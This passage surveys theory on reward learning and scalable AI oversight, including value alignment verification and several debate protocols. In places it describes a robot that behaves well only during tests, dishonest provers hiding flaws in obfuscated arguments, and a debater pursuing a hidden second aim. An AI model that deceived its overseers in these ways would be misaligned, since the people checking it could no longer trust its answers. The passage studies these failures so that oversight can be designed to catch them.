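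In a third experiment, the "botanical garden", the robot could see its rewards for both plants and cacti in the monitored half. The other half also contained plants of an unfamiliar type. When their code was 100, the robot watered them about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the monitored half. This code is the opposite of the code for a cactus, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this made the unfamiliar plants look like "super-plants". The count for the unfamiliar plants varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0.

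To make the robot more cautious, a second training method used 500 reward networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Such networks tend to give similar scores except in unfamiliar cases. Policy training repeatedly drew ten of the networks and improved the policy according to the average of the five lowest scores. The robot then watered the 100 plants only a fifth as often as before, and watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 17% more often. Using only the lowest score gave almost the same result.

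Caution may have worked here because the robot had already received feedback about cacti, so its networks had learned that some plants shouldn't get water. If every plant in the monitored half had been thirsty, all 500 networks might have predicted that cacti were thirsty too, in which case caution based on their agreement would not have stopped the robot from watering them.

### Two worlds that look the same

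Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, had earlier studied which hidden rewards an agent can learn about. In one example, an agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and must then choose "plus" or "minus" at every step. In one possible world, plus always leads to a state worth 1 and minus to a state worth 0. In the other, the two values are swapped. The agent's observation is blank whatever it does.

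The agent can never learn which world it is in, even though it knows what each state is worth and every mistake lasts only one step. If the two worlds are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that knew which world it was in would get 1 at every step after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected totals are 5 and 9.5. Pessimism doesn't favour either action, because either could be the one that earns nothing.

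Kosoy argues that an analysis of regret has to use the imperceptible reward itself. Suppose a designer replaces the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has seen. The agent's expected total is still 5, but the expected value is always 1/2, so every policy looks optimal. The regret then appears to be zero because the calculation omits the 4.5 points that the agent loses through ignorance.

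An agent that doesn't see a reward may still be able to get evidence about it. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never see the person she saves, but somebody could go and check. The plus-or-minus agent is more like a donor who cares about the welfare of a being whose existence has no observable effects.

### Rewards defined by experiments

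Kosoy excludes such cases by attaching rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies the probability of every observation that could follow, for every way the agent might act. Two situations that give the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function must also be continuous and affine. Continuity means, roughly, that differences that appear only in the distant future have little effect on the reward. A function is affine if the reward of a lottery between two states is the probability-weighted average of the two states' rewards.

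The second condition excludes some goals that sound reasonable. Suppose a cook can boil an egg or fry it, but not both, and learns only whether the result is good. In one box of eggs, half are good either way and half are bad either way. In another, half are good only for boiling and half only for frying. An egg drawn from either box has a 50% chance of boiling well and a 50% chance of frying well, so the two draws are the same instrumental state. A reward for eggs that are good both ways would average 0.5 in the first box and 0 in the second, but no experiment on one egg could reveal the difference.

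The average of an egg's chances of boiling well and frying well is an acceptable reward. To estimate it, the cook can toss a coin to choose the method, then score a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0. Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that eventually ends and whose average score equals the reward. Conversely, if an experiment is sure to end and its scores are bounded, its average score defines an instrumental reward function.

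The theorem's scores are right only on average. They can range from −2 to 2 for a reward between 0 and 1, so a single score may be a poor estimate. Each test uses up an egg, so the cook needs many eggs from the same box to average many scores.

Kosoy describes an extreme case in which an agent that wants paperclips pulls levers to move machinery that works on scrap metal inside a closed box. The agent can't see inside unless it opens a shutter, which makes the machinery jerk about and ruin whatever shape the metal had. It can learn by opening the shutter occasionally, but to make paperclips and keep them, it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

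A query to an ordinary reward oracle returns R(s, a) immediately and doesn't change the world. To make a query, this agent must carry out a course of action that takes time and destroys the shape it measures. When the agent receives the answer, it describes the shape the metal had before the shutter opened and no longer has.

### What the experiments cost

Kosoy also bounds the regret of an agent that uses such experiments. In this setting the agent sees the whole state of the world but doesn't know how the world works, and so may not know what a state is worth. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to experiment to learn whether gold is heavier.

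The agent follows a version of Thompson sampling with a compulsory experiment between one stretch of ordinary behaviour and the next. This avoids the usual failure of Thompson sampling, because the agent tests its reward whether or not the test looks worthwhile. As γ approaches 1, its average regret per step is at most about

[(τ + t) × D × (1 − γ)]^(1/3),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, D measures how complicated the set of possible reward functions is, and τ is the most that the agent can lose in total by being in a bad state instead of a good one.

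The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps n that matter to the agent. The average regret therefore falls as n^(−1/3), and the total grows as n^(2/3). The rate is the same for an agent that pays a fee each time it observes a reward, but here the agent loses time to experiments instead. Kosoy warns that other terms, which disappear as γ approaches 1, may be large in realistic problems.

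The bound also requires τ to be finite, so there can be no traps. A robot that burns dinner loses one evening's reward, but if it burns down the kitchen, it loses some reward every evening afterwards, and its total loss has no limit as n grows. An agent that has to learn from its own mistakes may find out that an action is a trap only by taking it. Experiments can also be traps, such as eating a wild mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous.

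### Rewards after the agent's destruction

An agent's own destruction is usually a trap, and it also ends the agent's experiments. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body. The sacrifice is worthwhile if it gives the person it guards time to escape. But a destroyed robot observes nothing, so its experiments can't distinguish between the futures that follow its destruction, and they all count as the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function must therefore give them all the same reward, whether the person lives or dies, while an oracle could tell the robot how good each outcome would be.

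One way round this is to model the destroyed robot as a ghost that can still observe the world but not affect it. Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. Another way is to give up the guarantee that the robot will learn, and have it act on its initial beliefs about what would happen without it. Its reward can then depend on things it will never observe, but nothing ensures that it will do well in the actual world.

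Kosoy prefers to give the robot an outside advisor who knows about the traps. The robot would rely on the advisor's beliefs about the world after the robot's destruction, and would help to shut itself down if the advisor recommended it. Kosoy thought a regret bound for this arrangement was plausible but left the proof to future work.

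## Does needing few queries make a problem easy?

An agent whose queries have been answered well still has to compute what to do. Suppose a caterer gives the meal-planning assistant a list of 400 items, each of which can be included in an order or left out, and every condition a good order must meet, such as "olives, or anchovies, or no bread". The assistant then knows the reward function exactly and needs no more queries. But there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible orders, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so it can't try them all. Good search programs solve many problems like this quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them.

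In a model with an oracle, we can therefore count reward queries, samples and computing time separately. Samples are the actions the learner tries in its environment, or the responses it draws from a language model. Computing time covers the work it does between queries and samples. A penalty for each query, as in active reinforcement learning, doesn't account for samples or computing time. Angluin's majority-vote strategy, for example, needs few queries but may need far too much computing time.

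### Explore first, ask later

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Dingwen Kong and Lin Yang have the agent learn as much as it can from the environment so that it can ask a person less. The agent first explores without external rewards, giving itself a bonus for actions whose consequences it is still unsure about, and records the situations and actions it meets. It then picks some of these cases and asks a person whether the action in each was good or bad. Finally, it computes a policy from the records and the answers, without returning to the environment. A meal-planning assistant would first find out which foods keep, which burn and which the shop runs out of, and only then ask the user about their tastes. It could reuse the same records for a user with different tastes.

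The agent chooses each question by comparing pairs of models of the person that roughly agree on the cases already chosen. It adds the case on which two such models differ most. This step doesn't use the person's answers, so the agent can write the whole questionnaire in advance.

The person can make mistakes. Let f\*(z) be the probability that she calls case z good. The true reward of z is 1 if f\*(z) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Kong and Yang assume that |f\*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every case. If she always has at least an 80% chance of giving the right answer, Δ is about 0.3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is then at most

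H × dim(F)² / Δ².

H is the number of steps in an episode, such as seven for a week of dinners. F is the set of models of the person that the agent considers, and dim(F) measures how varied they are. If each model is a set of weights on d features, dim(F) is roughly d. With seven dinners, ten features and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives about 7,800 queries. If the user is right only 60% of the time, Δ falls to 0.1 and the number rises to 70,000.

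The formula doesn't contain ε, which is how far the designer will let the agent's policy fall short of the best one. Each reward is 0 or 1 and each case has a clear majority answer, so a limited number of questions lets the agent get every recorded case right with high probability. Getting closer to the best policy therefore takes more exploration but no more questions.

That exploration can take an enormous number of episodes. For S states and A actions, the bound is about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With H = 7, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 233 million weeks of dinners, which might be possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. The method did far better than this in a small simulation. With Δ = 0.05, it came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 2,000 steps and 150 queries. To get within 0.02, it needed about 70 queries, while a learner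 that didn't choose its queries needed about 200.

The query bounds depend heavily on the noise assumption. It excludes close calls, such as a soup that the user calls good half the time, although Kong and Yang also discuss a weaker condition. It also makes her majority answer correct by definition, so if she usually approves of any dish with a pretty photograph, that preference counts as part of the true reward. The bounds also leave out computing time. Finding the two models that differ most is easy when the models are linear, but may be hard when F is richer.

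### Two questions for a rational robot

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) need only two queries in *Value Alignment Verification*, but they reverse the roles, so that a person who already knows the reward function questions a robot to check whether it shares her goals. A robot is ε-aligned in an environment if its expected return from every starting state is within ε of the best possible under her reward function. A robot that passes the test is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and their effects differ.

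The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. She then builds two environments. In each state between the extremes, the robot can stay there forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α.

Suppose living on stew is worth 0.6. A robot that agrees should refuse a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and accept one with a 65% chance. If it does both, it must value stew at between 0.55 and 0.65. In every state, the first environment offers a slightly unattractive gamble and the second offers a slightly attractive one, so the robot's policies in the two environments are enough to check all its rewards at once.

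The margin of 0.05 is ε(1 − γ)/2 with ε = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. At worst, the robot undervalues the best policy by 0.5 and overvalues its own by 0.5, so it loses at most 1 by choosing its own.

Each of the two queries returns a whole policy, so with a million states the two answers contain almost two million choices. Checking a reward still takes fewer queries than finding one. In earlier work that Brown and colleagues cite, the number of such queries a learner needed to discover the reward grew with log |S| + log(1/ε).

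The result depends even more on the robot's rationality. A rational robot always takes an action that is best by its own fixed reward function, so its choices in two artificial worlds reveal how it will rank outcomes everywhere else. Brown and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. If a robot does something harmful 1% of the time in some state, it has a 37% chance of behaving perfectly in 100 observations of that state. A robot that behaves well only during tests could pass every time. Even a rational robot could pass by luck if it values all states equally, because any behaviour is then optimal for it. The proof leaves this case out because it divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

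The tester also needs complete control over the environments. If the worst state is a house fire, the robot must believe that the gamble could start one. Otherwise the tester can't infer from the robot's choice how bad it thinks a fire is.

Brown and colleagues also tried a less idealised test in a driving simulator, where the tester could only ask the robot which of two drives it preferred. They built the questions from a person's comparisons. When a program simulated the person, one test made no mistakes with only six questions, drawn from a set of 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real human comparisons, accuracy was 72%.

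### When good answers are rare

With a language model, the samples are pieces of text. Foster and colleagues count calls to their reward oracle separately from calls to their sampling oracle, and use the second number as a stand-in for computing time. The weak sampling oracle draws responses from the base model, the pretrained model that the learner starts with. The strong one can also draw from reweighted versions of it:

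π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the base model, φ(x, y) is a list of d features of response y to prompt x, and θ gives each feature a weight. A smaller β lets the new model differ more from the base model.

The coverage coefficient, C, reflects how often the base model already gives good answers. It is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response above the base model's. If the best policy gives a particular correct proof half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 tries, C is at least 5,000. C is roughly the number of draws from the base model needed to get a good response.

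Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can't avoid this search. In their construction, one hidden response has a high reward and the base model rarely produces it. The learner can find it by drawing about C responses from the base model, or by submitting at least an eighth of all possible responses to the reward oracle. It can also try different weights θ until some version of the model is likely to produce the hidden response, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with d.

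The number of ratings can still be small. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, begins by drawing many pairs of responses from the base model. It requests ratings only when a pair differs in a way that the pairs already rated don't cover, so the number of ratings stays bounded however many pairs it draws. For rewards from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the whole algorithm needs at most about

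d² / (β × min(ε, β)) ratings and (C/β²) × (number of ratings)² draws.

With d = 10, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 5,000, that means 10,000 ratings and 50 trillion draws. Doubling C doubles the draws and leaves the ratings unchanged. In theory the algorithm counts as efficient because both numbers are polynomial in C and the other quantities. Fifty trillion draws would be impractical, though the bound may be far from tight.

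The lower bound applies to learners that have to find good responses by sampling them, so it doesn't cover a learner that gets the correct proof from a person.

Working in steps can also shorten the search. Suppose a proof has 30 lines, and the base model gets each line right half the time if the earlier lines are correct. A complete correct proof then appears about once in 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) draws. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues explores one step at a time, so the computation it needs depends on the coverage of single steps, which here is only 2. It works if the best policy has the reweighted form at every step, which doesn't follow from having that form for whole responses.

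### A lower bound that lost its premise

Foster and colleagues also studied a popular way to explore, which is to change the training objective so that the model itself tries unusual responses. They call a learner "proper" if it draws every response it submits for rating from one of the reweighted models. One such method, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² ratings however rare good answers are, but it must solve an optimisation problem for which nobody had a fast method. SpannerSampling is not proper, because it filters the base model's responses before submitting any.

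They prove that no proper learner can combine a polynomial number of ratings with a polynomial running time, even if the running time may grow with e^(1/β). The proof encodes a puzzle as a learning problem. The puzzle is to set a row of switches so that as many clauses as possible hold, where each clause specifies the positions of a few switches. Each response corresponds to a clause, and the weights θ correspond to a setting of the switches. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, the model almost always produces an empty response, whose rating is useless. The learner therefore has to come close to solving the puzzle before it can get a useful rating.

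The proof that the puzzle is hard assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the caterer's problem when each condition mentions at most three items. The original hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^(cn). The randomized version extends this claim to algorithms that make random choices.

Both versions of the hypothesis are now known to be false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found the company's algorithm and that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a program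 that verifies proofs. This algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomized algorithm that uses no random bits, so it refutes the randomized hypothesis as well.

This helps the caterer very little. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 967,000. But Foster and colleagues' theorem relied on the hypothesis that has now been refuted, so their reduction from the puzzle to the learning problem, though still correct, no longer gives a reason to believe that proper exploration is infeasible. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) makes the same point about results that relied on another recently refuted hypothesis.

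Brunner and colleagues propose to rebuild such results on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve every satisfiability problem of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. Brunner and colleagues prove that many older lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent, including some for randomized algorithms and for approximate solutions. The theorem about proper learners might still hold too, since it only rules out polynomial-time methods. However, its proof requires the puzzle to be hard to approximate in an unusual range of parameters, and someone would have to derive that from the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

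The lower bound on draws is unaffected because it counts calls to an oracle and doesn't depend on any hypothesis about computing time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) argues that the recent refutations show how important unconditional bounds like this one are, although such bounds are far harder to prove for general computation.

### Choosing well without knowing the reward

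Some sets of possible rewards are too varied for any number of labels to be enough. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) identifies exactly which sets these are when a learner has to pick a good response from several candidates. Every response is either good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known set R. In training, the learner receives prompts, each with k correctly labelled responses from the base model. It then has to choose a good response from k new ones to a new prompt.

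The base model must give a good response with probability at least γ. If the number of candidates, k, is at least (1/γ) × ln(1/ε), the candidates include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 47 candidates are enough.

A class R of reward functions "shatters" a set of response pairs, each pair answering a single prompt, if for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in R makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. The "alignment dimension" of R is the largest d for which R shatters some set of d pairs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can reach any desired reliability with finitely many training prompts if and only if this dimension is finite. Their method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

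Suppose the responses are curries, and the user likes every curry up to some level of heat that the assistant doesn't know. In any pair, the milder curry can be good while the hotter one is bad, but never the reverse. R therefore can't shatter even one pair, so its dimension is 0. The assistant needs no labels, because the mildest curry on offer is good if any of them is. It can keep choosing well without ever learning the user's limit.

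Now suppose she might instead like every curry above some heat level. In a single pair, either curry could be the better one. Across two pairs, the better curry must be the milder one both times or the hotter one both times, so two of the four combinations are impossible and the dimension is 1. From one good curry and one bad one of different heat, the assistant can work out whether to pick the mildest or the hottest from then on.

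If her tastes could follow any pattern over an endless supply of dishes, R would shatter any number of separate pairs, so the dimension would be infinite. Labels for a thousand dishes would give no information about the next one.

A finite dimension doesn't limit computing time or reduce the number of candidates needed from a poor base model. If only one response in a million is good, the same formula gives about 4.6 million candidates per prompt, and in this model of training somebody has to label them all.

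## How much work can a few human judgements check?

So far, each answer from the oracle has covered a whole menu, response or policy, but some judgements are too large for that. Suppose a nursery wants to know whether all 500 recipes in a collection are safe for a two-year-old. A dietitian who spends two minutes on each recipe needs almost 17 hours to answer that one question. A branch of AI safety theory studies how AI systems could do most of the checking, so that people need to answer only a few small questions.

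### A procedure that asks people questions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models such a task as an oracle Turing machine, an abstract computer that can query a black box called an oracle. Here the machine is a written procedure, and the oracle O is human judgement, which answers each small question with 0 or 1. The procedure computes the overall verdict from these answers.

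The nursery's procedure has 1,000 steps, two for each recipe. At each odd-numbered step, the dietitian judges whether a recipe is safe, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each even-numbered step updates a running verdict, which is 1 only if the previous verdict and the latest answer are both 1. Step 1,000 gives the verdict on the whole collection. The transcript is the list of all 1,000 results.

An AI system that knows a lot about nutrition could predict the dietitian's 500 answers and write the transcript in seconds, but the nursery would need a reason to believe the transcript. If the AI hides one unsafe recipe among the 500, a dietitian who checks ten at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

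Computer scientists know ways for a weak computer to check a long calculation by a powerful one. The classic methods need an exact definition of the whole calculation, and nobody has one for a dietitian's judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no method of this kind using a single AI works efficiently for every procedure that consults an oracle. When the verdict depends on every answer being right, the person checking would have to go through them all.

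### Two AIs and one disputed step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds a second AI to argue for the opposite answer before a judge with much less time or ability. Each AI earns a reward for winning. The researchers' original proof allowed both AIs to compute for an exponential number of steps. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest AI needs little more time than the procedure being checked takes, and the judge needs much less.

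The main version works as follows:

1. The first AI, the prover, claims that the collection is safe and writes out the whole transcript.
2. The second AI, the critic, names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks only whether the step follows from them. The prover wins if it does.

Suppose recipe 137 contains whole nuts. The dietitian would answer 0 at step 273, and the running verdict should be 0 from step 274 onwards. A prover who wants to end with a 1 can put a false 1 at step 273. Every later step then follows correctly from the ones before it, so the critic has to name step 273. The judge shows recipe 137 to the dietitian, who settles the debate in two minutes. The prover could instead write the correct 0 at step 273 and a false 1 at step 274, but then the judge can see the mistake without asking anyone.

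For a procedure of any length, if the final result is wrong, the transcript must have a first incorrect step. Everything before that step is correct, so the step can't follow from it, and the judge will find the mistake by checking it. If the whole transcript is correct, any step the critic names will pass the check. For a procedure with T steps and questions of length l, the debaters need time of order T log T and the judge needs time of order l log T. The number of human judgements is constant, and here it is at most one, even for a million-step procedure, where the critic would need 20 bits instead of 10 to name the step.

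This version lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets the participants question separate copies of each AI, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call cross-examination. Without cross-examination, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed section. The prover states what the running verdict was after step 500, the critic says which half contains the mistake, and after ten rounds one step is left. The judge's time then also depends on how much memory the procedure uses.

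The prover can also propose the solution itself, such as a new menu with an argument for its safety. The same bounds hold if people could in principle check the whole argument.

The critic finds step 273 only because it can predict what a dietitian would say about whole nuts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count such predictions as computation, and only the judge's questions as human judgements. They intend these judgements to be used in training. After training, the two AIs still debate, but the user trusts the prover's answer unless the critic objects.

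*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits from the question and the transcript that a judge needs for a correct verdict. If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The prover writes down the output of every gate, the critic names one gate, and the judge reads that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

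They also prove that the problems a judge can decide with a number of queries proportional to log n are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, unlimited time and one moderately long hint for each question length. They conclude that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That seems optimistic, because their own bound gives 63 if the checking circuit has n³ gates. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the function is fixed and known to everyone. It does not show how the count would change for questions about human values.

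### When people disagree

Dietitians may disagree about a recipe, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also let the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of answering 1 for each question. The prover now states this probability at every step, and the two AIs draw the result together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. The resulting number is uniformly random if either AI picked at random, so neither can rig the draw alone. If the critic thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate and the judge puts that question to many people.

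One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. The prover leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This leaves room for small lies, which can add up. Suppose each of the nursery's 500 recipes has a 99.9% chance of a yes. The procedure then approves the collection with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A prover that rounds every probability up to 100% raises this to 100% as well, even though each statement is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

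The theorem therefore assumes that the procedure M is "K-Lipschitz", which limits how far errors in the answers can move the result. For any other oracle O′,

|P(M approves, using O) − P(M approves, using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

In the nursery's case, a difference of 0.001 moves the result by 0.39, so K is at least 394. Suppose instead that the procedure checks only whether most recipes get a yes, and that each recipe has a 90% chance of a yes. Changing the outcome would then take an error of about 40 percentage points, so K for that collection is between 2 and 3.

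The theorem also requires the procedure to approve with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. An honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². K never has to exceed roughly T, the number of steps, but the debate reduces the number of human judgements needed only if K grows more slowly than √T.

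For a fixed K, the number of answers doesn't depend on T, but it is very large. The judge has to detect an error of about 1/(600K) in a probability, and the published protocol uses 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers to do this, or about 20 million for K = 1. At 3.6 seconds each, the pace of the human raters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people would spend about 20,000 hours on one disputed step. The nursery would need far fewer answers if it just asked its 500 questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

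### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. For a large computer program, that could mean explaining every line. In recursive debate, the prover instead splits its claim into a few subclaims and the critic picks one to attack. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. With nine subclaims at each of five levels, there are 59,049 claims at the bottom, and each debate reaches only one of them.

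A dishonest prover can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors. The prover claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the critic can't tell which. It has a one in ten chance of guessing right, and if it does, it faces ten smaller ranges. Both AIs know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

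In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the second AI, called the estimator, only states how likely the subclaims are to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns points in proportion to the error if it has the direction right, and loses points otherwise. Until the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, it uses a human judgement.

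In the example, the estimator can predict that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. A prover that can't locate the factor will usually pick a range without one, and the estimate for that range is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little.

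An honest prover can fail to prove a true claim for the same reason. Suppose that all 500 recipes are safe and the prover lists them as 500 subclaims. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is unsafe and that each has a 0.2% chance of being that one. It then rejects the true claim, although its estimate for each recipe is off by only 0.2 percentage points.

To exclude such cases, the protocol's guarantee for honest provers requires their arguments to be "ρ-stable". This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. The argument about the recipes has ρ = 500. Suppose instead that the claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning two of those six. If the two are chosen at random, each of the six is overturned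 with probability 1/3 but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is only 3.

The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired in the July 2026 version. The repaired version has two guarantees for arguments with q subclaims at each of d levels.

The first is for honest provers. Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, an AI of the prover's ability can answer every subclaim that arises, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. An honest prover then has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ. The second guarantee holds for every prover. Some estimator can keep its average payoff to at most

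P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the designer can make as small as desired. This guarantee doesn't require stability, so a prover can't profit from lying in an unstable argument. The price is that an honest prover may lose if it has only unstable arguments to offer.

A small margin requires a lot of computation. The estimator may need on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² calls to the prover's abilities, where n is the length of the question. With q = 9, d = 5 and ρ = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/729. If η is a tenth of that, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ × n calls, ignoring constants.

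Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe what training should achieve if the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. The prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the knowledge and stability requirements each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy in the example, each requirement may fail on at most one question in 72,900.

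### Choosing a claim to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover lists its subclaims with an answer to each. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

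In the example with nine studies, the critic picks one at random from the six that the prover calls favourable. If most of the nine don't support the drug, the prover is wrong about at least two of these six, so the critic has at least a 1/3 chance of picking a false claim, even if it doesn't know which claims are false.

If the conclusion is false, a debate over d levels has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of ending at a false claim that a person can recognise, or 1/243 for ρ = 3 and d = 5. Each debate takes one human judgement, and 1,000 debates catch a false conclusion with probability at least 98%, whereas judging every claim at the bottom level would take 59,049 judgements. An honest prover never loses if it knows the answers and can find an argument with low enough sensitivity at every level.

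In this protocol, honesty is a debater's best strategy whatever the other debater does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against false claims holds only on average over questions, and the estimator's strategy has to fit the particular prover.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these arguments. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the claims at the bottom are different. A protocol that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − δ then needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d answers from the oracle. For 90% reliability in the example, that is about 194. This bound counts the critic's predictions of human judgement as well as people's actual answers, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate needing only one answer from a person. In that protocol, the critic may have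 to predict all 59,049 answers before it can name a wrong one. For the nursery's 500 recipes, ρ is 500, so there is no shortcut.

The lower bound applies to protocols that use human judgement as a black box. To do better than the bound, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers.

A correct verdict also does not determine what else the judge takes from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can pursue a second aim through its choice of arguments with little effect on its chance of winning.

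### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to these theorems is that they assume a task breaks down into steps that people judge correctly, or at least correctly on average. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras raised this problem themselves in 2023, asking what happens if the debaters can predict human judgement only approximately, or if the judge's oracle answers some questions wrongly.

In the nursery's case, an honest prover could lose because its predictions are only approximate. If it predicts each of the dietitian's answers with 99% accuracy, the chance that it gets all 500 right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A critic that spots one mistake wins the debate, even if every recipe is safe.

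A judge's mistakes can also make the wrong side win. If the dietitian wrongly believes that whole nuts are fine for two-year-olds, a critic that correctly names step 273 loses, and asking the same dietitian again won't help. Random slips also weaken the newer protocol. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest prover loses 1% of its debates, while a dishonest one may lose only 1.4%. A single loss therefore no longer proves that the prover is dishonest, though the judge can tell the two rates apart with enough debates.

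Judges may also err more often in one direction than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used AI systems as judges, and in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers.

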